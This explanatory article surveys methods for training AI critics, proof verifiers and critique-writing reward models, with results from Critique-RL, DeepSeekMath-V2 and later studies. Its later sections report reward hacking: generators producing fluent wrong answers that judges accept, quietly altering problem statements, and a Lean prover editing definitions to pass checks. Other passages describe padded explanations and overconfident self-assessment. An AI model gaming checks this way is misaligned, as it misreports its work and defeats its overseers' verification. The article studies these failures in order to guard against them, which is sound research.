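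verdict score = share of unmet requirements it flags + share of met requirements it passes − 1

Suppose a page meets seven of its ten requirements. A critic that approves everything is right on 70 percent of them, but its verdict score is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A critic that flags two of the three unmet requirements and wrongly flags one of the seven met requirements scores 0.67 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.52. The verdict reward in Critique-RL, by contrast, does reward a critic for approving every requirement on a mostly good page.

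The helpfulness score is the average test score of three revisions minus the score of the original page. For the first 15 updates, the critic's reward was the verdict score alone. After that, it was the helpfulness score plus 0.2 times the verdict score. The table compares this schedule with the alternatives on two benchmarks of working web pages.

| Training | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
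| Writing and revising, no critic | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Critic rewarded for verdicts only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Critic rewarded for helpfulness only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Critic rewarded for both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

The staged version did best on both benchmarks. Its lead was large on WebGen-Bench, but on WebRise it beat the verdict-only version by only one point, which could be chance. Two of the critics led to worse pages on WebRise than revising without a critic, so a critic trained with a poor reward may not be worth using.

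Much of the improvement came from training the model to write and revise pages, not only to criticise them. When the researchers adapted Critique-RL to the task, training only the critic, the pages scored 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, lower than the 31.1 scored by the same process with no training. But Critique-RL is a competing method, and their adaptation may not have shown it at its best.

### Judging advice when there is no right answer

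Stories, summaries and research reports have no answer key, so developers need another source of rewards. For news summaries, Critique-RL had the critic give a score from 1 to 10 and rewarded it for coming close to a reward model's score. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 points. However, a verdict counts as "correct" under this method only because it agrees with the reward model.

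Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, based the critic's reward only on the revisions. The generator wrote five revisions for each critique, and the reward was the share that a judge model preferred to the original, with ties counting as half. Training a small critic this way raised the win rate of revisions based on its advice, compared with the originals, from 70.8 to 81.1 percent. But revisions the generators made without a critic won 72.6 percent of the time. A vague critique can therefore earn a high reward for an improvement the generator would have made anyway.

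Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this by checking whether the critique caused the improvement. They also wanted advice that a particular generator could follow, because critiques that look better can be less useful. In one test, two critics reviewed the same martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested a few local changes, such as adding a former rival, and the generator made most of them. The larger critic proposed redesigning the story's symbolism, motives, climax and dialogue together. A judge model rated the larger critic's advice higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the generator followed it much less closely (3.50 against 8.75).

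The reward comes from a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, which gives four scores from 1 to 10: how accurate, specific, important and actionable the critique is; how closely the revision follows it; how much the targeted aspect improves; and how faithful the critique and revision are to the original request. It then gives an overall score on the same scale, and only this score is used as the reward. The judge is instructed to give a low score if the critique is vague or if the text improved for unrelated reasons. But no formula combines the four scores into the overall one, so a critique could earn credit without doing well on all four.

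To see whether the scores depended on the judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 critiques and revisions, four for each of 200 requests. The two judges' highest-scoring choices overlapped for 89.5 percent of requests. When both judges had a preference within a pair, they preferred the same one 77.9 percent of the time. This makes it unlikely that the reward reflects only one model's quirks, although two models can share a preference that people don't.

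Kim and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered. They had an 8-billion-parameter generator revise the same texts with different feedback, and compared the gains on a writing benchmark where the first texts scored 72.33:

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| General advice, the same for every text | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critiques of other texts | +0.55 |
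| The untrained gpt-oss-120B's critique | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for its critiques' quality | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic trained with the full score | +2.78 |

About a third of the full gain therefore came from having a second try. The rest depended on receiving a critique of the right text, since critiques of other texts were slightly worse than no feedback. The critic trained with the more complicated reward beat one rewarded only for better revisions by just 0.67 points.

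### Why a fixed critic goes stale

A critic can also be used to train the generator to make better first attempts. If the critic then stays the same, its advice may become less useful. It may keep warning about mistakes the generator no longer makes, overlook subtler ones, or suggest only simple changes after the generator has become capable of larger revisions.

Kim and colleagues therefore alternated between training the critic and training the generator for three rounds. In each round, they first trained the critic on revisions by the current generator. The generator then produced new revisions with the critic's help, and a judge that couldn't see the critiques picked those that were better than the original texts. Finally, the researchers trained the generator to prefer these revisions to the originals.

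After three rounds of alternating between training the critic and training the generator, the generator's first attempts scored 76.72 on the writing benchmark, compared with 75.96 when the researchers trained each once, critic first, on the same total amount of data. In a blind comparison on 50 requests, human readers preferred the alternating version 36 times and the other version 5 times, with 8 ties. The improvement looks real, but it may not all be due to the updated critic, because alternating also meant that the generator learned from revisions of its more recent texts.

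In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked directly for staleness in agents that shop online, do household tasks in a text game, run simulated science experiments and search for answers. They collected failures from early, middle and late in training and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each. The common causes changed during training, though some persisted throughout in the household and science tasks.

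In their method, the agent attempts a task and a reward model scores the attempt. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again with each one. Both models then learn from the results using GRPO, so the critic changes at every step rather than in separate rounds. Its reward is:

reward = ln((1.1 − score before) ÷ (1.1 − score after))

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic a reward of about 0.05, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. The formula encourages the critic to look for the small remaining flaws in good attempts, which become more common as the agent improves. When the researchers rewarded the plain difference in scores instead, the shopping agent's final score fell from 90.03 to 86.69.

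They also repeated the training with a frozen critic. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter agent:

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic updated with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Search questions | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

The frozen critic did worse than the updated one on every task, and on two of them it did worse than no critic. But if it was frozen from the start, it also missed all the training that the updated critic received, so the results in the table could reflect staleness, lack of training, or both. Staleness better explains the shopping results, where the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even when the critic is updated, both models can pick up the reward model's mistakes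 because both learn from it.

### A critic trained on an agent's final result

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) test staleness more cleanly in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. They stopped an agent at a random step, had the critic write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue from the same point with each one. The critic's reward was 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. Training required no example critiques. It also required no reward for correct verdicts, since an unfinished task has no answer to judge. After training, the agent decided when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

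On questions that required combining facts from several supplied passages, a 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 21.56 percent of the time alone and 46.88 percent with the trained critic. The researchers then trained the agent directly until it stopped improving, at 49.69 percent without help. The old critic, which had added 25 points before this training, now added only 2. A new critic trained with the improved agent added almost 14, raising its success rate to 63.56 percent.

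The old critic still helped when the improved agent had to search Wikipedia instead of using supplied passages. It raised the agent's success rate from 19.69 to 24.44 percent, while the new critic raised it to 23.38 percent. The difference between the critics is within the margin of error, and the new critic had practised only with supplied passages.

### Does a critic work with other generators?

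A critic tailored to one generator might be less useful to others. Kim and colleagues tested this by training three critics, each with a different generator, and using each critic to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained with that model raised its writing score by 3.63 points, while the critics trained with two smaller models raised it by 2.75 and 2.29 points. Most of the benefit carried over, but the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic raised the score by 3.08 points, more than either of the critics trained with smaller models. Developers who can't train a critic for their own generator may do better with a larger general-purpose model.

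Polezhaev and colleagues found stronger transfer. They gave their critic, trained with a 4-billion-parameter agent, to three larger agents it had never advised. The table shows success rates on questions with supplied passages:

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 34.75% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 45.31% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
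| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 34.44% | 30.19% | 51.00% |

Kimi K3 did worse with its own advice than with none, but much better with advice from the small trained critic. The trained critic helped less when the agents searched Wikipedia, adding 6.2 points for Kimi K3 and only 0.8 for each of the others.

The critics also helped with some tasks they hadn't trained on. The critic that had practised with Wikipedia raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 50.31 to 58.12 percent on simulated customer service for a shop. But the critic that had practised with supplied passages lowered the same agent's success rate on a web research test from 48.83 to 44.53 percent.

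The skill that carries over may be giving advice about how to work, rather than finding errors. On the web research test, the small agent did best after advice about what to search for next, and the large one after advice to stop searching and answer. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so these comparisons don't show which advice caused the improvement.

A critic that helps many generators can still miss the mistakes it would make itself. This is a risk because researchers often start the critic and the generator from the same model, and the web page study uses one model for both. None of these experiments tests whether a critic misses more errors in its own generator's answers than in another generator's.

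The source of the reward affects whether training can correct a blind spot that the critic shares with its generator. If verdicts are scored against an answer key, a critic that approves its generator's mistake loses the verdict reward, even if neither model had any sign that the answer was wrong. A judge model that misses the same mistake would not penalize the critic.

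## How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its proof critic's claims

A critic rewarded for correct verdicts, as in the first stage of Critique-RL, can reject a flawed answer for an invented reason and still get full credit. DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained a critic for mathematical proofs, so it trained a second model to check the critic's claims. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes the system.

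CTRL's reward depends on whether the revised program passes its tests. That kind of reward isn't available for proofs, which have no tests to run and often no final answer to check. Even when there is a final answer, a model can reach it through bad reasoning.

DeepSeek calls its critic a verifier. The verifier reads a math problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the flaws it finds and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with fatal errors or severe gaps gets 0.

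For training, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs on the same scale. The verifier's first reward was:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A format check reduced this to zero if the response lacked either a summary of problems or a score.

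### The right score for an invented reason

Suppose a proof assumes in step 6 what it is meant to prove, and the expert gives it 0. A critique that identifies the circular step and gives the proof 0 earns the full reward, but so does one that gives it 0 after falsely claiming that step 2 divides by zero.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques. The experts judged whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score, and again gave 0, 0.5 or 1. A "meta-verifier" trained on these ratings reads a critique, writes down what is wrong with it, and rates it. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating:

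reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

The table applies both rewards to the circular proof. The ratings are invented.

| Critique | Verifier's score | Meta-verifier's rating | First reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the circular step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a division by zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Points out the circular step but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
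| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Critique-RL adds its two rewards, so a critic can offset a low reward on one with a high one on the other. DeepSeekMath-V2 multiplies its rewards, so a verifier that invents a problem loses its whole reward even if it scores the proof accurately. But the meta-verifier rates only the problems that the critique reports. Missing a problem lowers the verifier's reward only if it makes the score wrong, so once the verifier has found one fatal error, finding a second is unlikely to raise its reward. A critique that reports only one fatal error is enough for scoring a proof but less helpful for repairing it.

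Training with the combined reward raised the average rating of the verifier's critiques on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed equally accurate. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more truthful. Shao and colleagues don't report expert ratings of the improved critiques, which would have settled the question.

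Later experiments give better reasons to reward a critic for its explanations. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one verifier only on its verdicts and another on how well its whole critique agreed with an expert's analysis. The first caught 67.3 percent of flawed proofs and the second 72.1 percent, and they accepted about the same share of sound ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is four or five proofs at most. Their meta-verifier could also read the expert's analysis, which made its task much easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

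Kong and colleagues also measured how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In a larger test, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of the flawed proofs, but it rejected only 55.1 percent with an explanation that matched the expert's. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) covers a simpler task in which the quality of an explanation can be calculated exactly. A small model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and a program worked out which features of the request mattered. A reward for the verdict alone distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones no better than chance. The model nearly always got the verdict right, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

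When the model was rewarded for citing relevant features, with no penalty for irrelevant ones, it padded its explanations. Its reward rose to 0.974 while the explanations' true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.692. With an exact reward that also penalised irrelevant features, quality rose to 0.871. A proof critic can pad its list of problems in the same way, and the meta-verifier is meant to prevent this.

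Rewarding only verdicts can also make a critic's writing worse. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes verifiers that begin to repeat phrases or give abrupt verdicts with almost no justification. If the verdict is right, training reinforces the bad writing. The paper's remedy is a second model that cancels the reward for garbled text. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent account of an invented error would still pass.

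### Rewarding the generator for admitting flaws

DeepSeek built the verifier mainly to train a proof generator, which starts as a copy of the verifier and learns to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. Shao and colleagues noticed that when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

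reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward)

self-assessment reward = (1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verification rating

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows with matching scores assume that the written self-assessment is rated 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the generator scores it as worthless and nothing if it scores it as perfect. Fixing a flawed proof earns much more than scoring it accurately, so the generator's best strategy is to find and repair problems before answering.

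All of this depends on the verifier being right. If it gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the generator earns the full reward for calling the proof perfect but only 0.76 for calling it worthless. The self-assessment reward therefore discourages honesty on proofs the verifier misjudges.

The generator also uses its self-assessments to revise its proofs. Hard problems can take more than the 128,000 tokens available for one response, so the researchers gave the generator its previous proof and assessment and asked for a better version. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the average score rose substantially as they raised the limit to eight versions. When the generator used its own scores to pick the best proof from 32 such sequences, the chosen proofs scored well above average. DeepSeek's verifier graded these proofs, so the gains partly reflect agreement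 between two closely related models.

### Labels from repeated checks

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find and its proofs take experts longer to score. In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced the experts' labels with automatic ones:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. Whenever a critique reports a problem, the meta-verification step runs several times. The critique counts as valid if a majority of the runs confirm it.
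3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose one check finds a real problem in 40 percent of flawed proofs and reports a false one in 5 percent of sound proofs. If eight checks are independent and a single report is enough to reject a proof, then:

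flawed proofs caught = 1 − 0.6⁸ = 98%

sound proofs flagged = 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

Eight checks catch nearly every flawed proof but also flag a third of the sound ones. The table compares the possible rules, assuming that meta-verification confirms 90 percent of real problems and 10 percent of false ones.

| Rule for rejecting a proof | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check reports a problem | 40% | 5% |
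| At least five of eight checks report a problem | 17% | Almost none |
| Any of eight checks reports a problem | 98% | 34% |
| Any of eight checks reports a problem that meta-verification confirms | 97% | 4% |

Majority voting does worse than a single check here, because most checks miss the flaw and outvote the few that find it. Confirming each report keeps almost all the benefit of repeated checking and removes most false alarms. This works only if confirming a problem is easier than finding one, which is the hope behind critics in general. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures.

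### Rejecting a proof after one complaint

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) leave out the confirmation step and reject a proof as soon as any check reports an error. In their tests on olympiad solutions, this rule's results improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting made almost no difference.

They also found that additional checks work better on parts of the proof than on the whole proof again. Their "progressive" method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded solutions, the share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66 percent with one check to 82 percent with up to seven, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell from 92 to 85 percent.

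Some of those lost "sound" proofs weren't sound. Huang and colleagues read samples of the complaints about proofs that the benchmark's graders had marked correct:

| Model doing the checks | Critical error missed by the graders | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The researchers were judging their own method on small samples, but the contrast with the small Qwen model is clear. Confirming each report is essential when most of a verifier's reports are false, and less important when few are.

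Strong verifiers have more trouble with nitpicks. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. If one complaint is enough to reject a proof, a nitpick is as harmful as a false alarm. DeepSeek's intermediate score limits this harm, and its meta-verifier also has to judge whether a problem is serious enough to justify the score.

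The arithmetic above also assumes that the checks are independent, but checks by the same model are not. Kong and colleagues measured this with their own verifier. A single check accepted 81.4 percent of sound proofs and caught 77.0 percent of flawed ones. If eight independent checks with those rates all had to accept a proof, they would pass only 19 percent of sound proofs and catch nearly every flawed one. Eight checks actually accepted 79.4 percent of sound proofs and caught 85.0 percent of flawed ones.

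Repeating the check therefore rejected far fewer sound proofs than the formula predicts, but it also missed 15 percent of the flawed ones. This verifier seems to rarely or never detect some errors, and more votes from the same model won't reveal them.

### Which results human experts graded

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used repeated checking to guide a search. The generator wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times, which is 4,096 checks before any revision. It then revised the best proofs using critiques, mostly ones that had found problems. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. The final generator did all the checking itself, so there was no separate model to catch errors it tended to miss.

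Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs from three competitions:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The first two results were good enough for gold medals. When the system solved a problem completely, its proof passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the generator could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. This is better evidence for the verifier than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 because people outside the training loop decided which proofs were correct, but it covers only 24 problems.

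Experts also graded DeepSeek's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on another 91 school-competition problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs. That comparison is weaker evidence because only DeepSeek's generator was trained to score well with that verifier.

These results were impressive in November 2025, but much smaller models soon caught up. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report that their 30-billion-parameter model, SU-01, also scored 35 of 42 points on IMO 2025, according to human graders. DeepSeekMath-V2 supplied the proof rewards for the last stage of SU-01's training.

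Verifiers cannot yet replace expert grading. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 frontier models and found that they fell short of expert-level agreement.

### Proofs that fool a verifier

Training a model on a verifier's scores makes it produce more of any kind of proof that the verifier wrongly accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by Wang (2026) shows how this can happen in a simple setting, where small models learned school mathematics and the only reward was another model's judgement of whether the answer was correct. During training, a 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 69 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to accepting 90 percent, but the share that were correct went from 61 to 59 percent. Rewarding the same model for answers that were actually correct raised its accuracy by about 5 points.

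The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent and looked like ordinary solutions. One was correct until it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the best one in the main experiments accepted about half of them by the end. Wang's judges answered only yes or no, without writing a critique, so a verifier that has to examine each step may be harder to fool.

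A proof whose steps are all correct can also fool a verifier if it proves something other than the original problem. *QED* (2026), about a system of several models that attempts open problems, reports that models sometimes subtly changed the problem by adding an assumption, weakening the conclusion, or presenting a proof of a special case as a proof of the whole theorem. DeepSeek instructs its verifier to give 0 to a proof that doesn't address the required problem. But *QED* also reports that a single model asked to check the statement, citations, logic and individual steps all at once tended to miss critical issues, so checking the statement separately may be safer.

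Training against a proof grader doesn't always lead to obvious gaming. In *QED-Nano*, an unrelated project, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model using rewards from a language model that graded its proofs against a detailed marking scheme for each problem. An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the finished model's proofs and found no clear sign that they were gaming the grader. The evaluator and the automatic grader disagreed substantially on only one problem, where a long calculation contained an algebraic error and too many gaps. However, this comparison used Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests, rather than the smaller model that supplied the training rewards, so it doesn't show how often the training grader was fooled.

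SU-01 used DeepSeekMath-V2 as a reward model. Before sending proofs to it, SU-01 replaced responses that contained stray formatting markers or severe repetition with a harmless fallback answer. These filters stop crude tricks, but they would not catch a well-written proof with a subtle gap.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof languages such as Lean avoid most of these difficulties. Every step is written in the formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. No critic has to judge whether the argument is valid, and fluent writing doesn't make a false proof more likely to pass.

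The checks around Lean can still have loopholes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a model to write Lean proofs, and its success rate rose sharply after about 80 steps. Their checks confirmed that the code compiled and that the theorem's statement was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the statement, including the definitions it relied on. Of 1,024 proofs by the model that had learned to exploit this loophole, 97.6 percent passed these checks, but only 27.9 percent passed a stricter check that also looked for such edits.

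The team closed this loophole with an ordinary program and resumed training. After that, 48.7 percent of the model's proofs passed the stricter check. It is much harder to fix a language model that accepts plausible but false arguments.

Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so someone still has to compare the two. It also can't check an argument until someone has translated it into formal code, so a proof written only in ordinary mathematical prose still needs a reader, human or AI, who can find its mistakes.

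## Turning written critiques into reward labels and training signals

The DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier writes a full critique of each proof, but during training the generator learns only from the resulting scores. Some researchers give the text a larger role by training reward models to write a critique before scoring an answer, so that the score depends on the critique's content. Others train the generator directly on the critique.

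### Reward models that write before they score

An ordinary reward model produces its score immediately, without any reasoning in words. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the Elo formula:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) had the reward model write a critique first and then score the answer with the critique in view. They trained it in three steps:

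1. A large model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote critiques of both answers in each pair, and a smaller model learned to imitate them.
2. The smaller model wrote its own critiques of the same answers, and these replaced the large model's.
3. The smaller model learned to score answers using its own critiques, while still practising writing them.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, writing critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter model. When the researchers used the scores to pick the best of 16 answers to difficult user requests, the chosen answers' win rate against a fixed opponent rose by only 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 points for the larger one.

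The second step was essential. When the models learned to score from the large model's critiques instead of their own, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 and 3.03 points. That would leave the 8-billion-parameter model about a point worse than an ordinary reward model that writes no critiques. The models had probably learned to rely on good critiques, but in use they had only their own weaker ones.

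Some of the improvement may simply come from learning from the large model, since the ordinary reward models never saw its critiques. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) also found that larger models' critiques generally helped more, and that a small set written by people did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Rewarding the reasons behind a preference

A generative reward model reads two answers, writes a critique comparing them, and picks one. Developers often reward it just for picking the answer that people preferred. But a random guess is right half the time, so they often reward critiques with bad reasons.

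*EnGRICH* uses human critiques to reward better reasons. They are expensive, so only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs have one. The method therefore tries to learn what a good critique should mention and apply that to the other 48,000 pairs:

1. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a list of key points, each making a specific claim about one of the answers.
2. A "rubric generator" learns to write such a list from the question and the two answers alone, so it also works on pairs without a human critique.
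3. A "verifier" compares the reward model's critique with the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

Suppose one key point is that response B calculates 50 × 4.18 × 12 as 3009.6 when the answer is 2508. A critique that corrects the product matches this point. A critique that only calls response B less detailed misses it, and one that praises the calculation gets it wrong. The score and reward are:

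key-point score = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

reward = 1 + 0.5 × key-point score if the choice is right, 0 if it is wrong, −1 if the format is invalid

The table shows four invented critiques of a pair with four key points.

| Choice | Matched | Missing | Incorrect | Key-point score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
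| Right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A right choice always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, even if the list of key points is bad. But the score covers only points on the list, so a critique that also includes a made-up problem not on the list isn't penalized for it. This reward therefore does little to prevent false alarms.

The key points also help when all eight critiques of a pair lead to the wrong choice. Their rewards are then equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. The researchers give the reward model one of its failed critiques and the labelled key points, but not the right choice, and have it try again. If the new critique leads to the right choice, it replaces the failed one, and the model is trained to write it without seeing the key points.

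The rubric generator's training also continues. On pairs without human critiques, it receives a higher reward for rubrics that score critiques with the right choice above critiques with the wrong one.

The table gives the average accuracy of two reward models on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
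| Reward for right choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The human critiques raised accuracy mainly by giving the rubric generator a good start. Results improved as the researchers raised the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, but the critiques alone did not produce the gain of about three points over rewarding right choices. When the researchers used key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average was 67.4 percent, the same as with no key points at all. When they stopped training the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques, the average was 66.7 percent.

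### Matching a critique to a human one, claim by claim

To test whether the critiques themselves had improved, the researchers had GPT-5.5 split each one into separate claims. It then compared every claim with every point in the human critique and gave credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each claim could count towards only one human point.

agreement = 2 × total credit ÷ (claims in the model's critique + points in the human critique)

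If a model makes five claims, the human critique has four points, and the total credit is 2, agreement is (2 × 2) ÷ (5 + 4), or 44 percent. Unlike the training reward, this measure falls with every extra claim that matches nothing. The measure builds on *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which reduces human critiques to specific points backed by evidence and drops vague remarks such as "needs improvement".

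By this measure, the Gemma critiques had only 19.4 percent agreement with the human ones, compared with 15.0 percent when the researchers removed the key-point reward. A claim with no match in the human critique may still be true, because the person may have left out a real flaw.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) introduced a more forgiving measure that counts only reasons strong enough to decide the choice. A correct choice counts as unreliable if its critique scores 0.5 or less for agreement with the human's decisive reasons. The key-point reward lowered the share of correct choices that were unreliable from 25.8 to 17.1 percent. The reward model's critiques therefore usually matched the main human reason but not the details.

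Better reward models also trained a better generator, most clearly on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions. A small model scored 84.8 percent before training. Its score fell to 83.7 percent after training with the reward model that had learned only from right choices, but rose to 87.1 percent when trained with the *EnGRICH* reward model instead.

### Learning to answer well without the critic

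With a reward model, the generator still receives only a number. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the generator read the critique. Their generator, Llama-3.1-8B, answered a question, received a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and answered again.

Users want a good first answer, which the generator must write without a critique. If developers simply reward both the first attempt and the one that follows a critique, the generator may learn to use critiques well without getting better at first attempts. Song and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this.

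The "self distillation" method treats the revised answer as an example of what the first answer should have been. Training changes the probability of giving that answer in response to the question alone, using this weight:

weight of a revised answer = its reward − average reward of the first attempts

Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, for an average reward of 0.25, and all eight revisions are right. Each revision has a weight of 0.75 (its reward of 1 minus 0.25), so the generator learns to give such answers on the first attempt. A wrong revision would have a weight of −0.25 and become less likely. Standard GRPO would compare the revisions with their own average, which is 1, so every weight would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from them, even though the critiques had led to eight correct revisions.

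In theory, this method needs a correction because the generator wrote the revisions after seeing a critique but is learning to write them without one. The correction is a product of probability ratios, one for each token, so it can become very large or very small in a long answer. Song and colleagues got more stable training and better results by leaving it out, though this introduces some bias.

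In the "feedback modeling" method, the generator also learns to predict what the critic will write about its answer:

objective = total reward for both attempts − λ × prediction error

The prediction error is the negative log probability of the critique's words, and λ sets its weight. Predicting critiques gives the generator something to learn from every failed attempt. The researchers' theoretical analysis, which uses a simplified model of early training, suggests that this can teach the generator features of a problem that it would barely learn from its rare successes.

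The table shows the quality of first answers, without any critique. Story writing is scored from 1 to 10 by a language model.

| Task | Before training | Reward for one attempt | Reward for both attempts | Self distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
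| Shortest path through a maze | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH500, trained on DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (LitBench) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods did far better on two of the puzzles than rewards alone. On the matrix puzzles, rewarding both attempts was nearly enough. On mathematics, the gains over ordinary training were only 2 to 4 points.

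One published critique may explain why the puzzle results are so good. The generator's first answer was that a maze had no solution. The critic pointed out a valid move the generator had missed, then listed every square on a route to the destination. The generator's second answer followed that route exactly, so the small model was learning partly from a larger model's solutions, as well as from explanations of its own mistakes.

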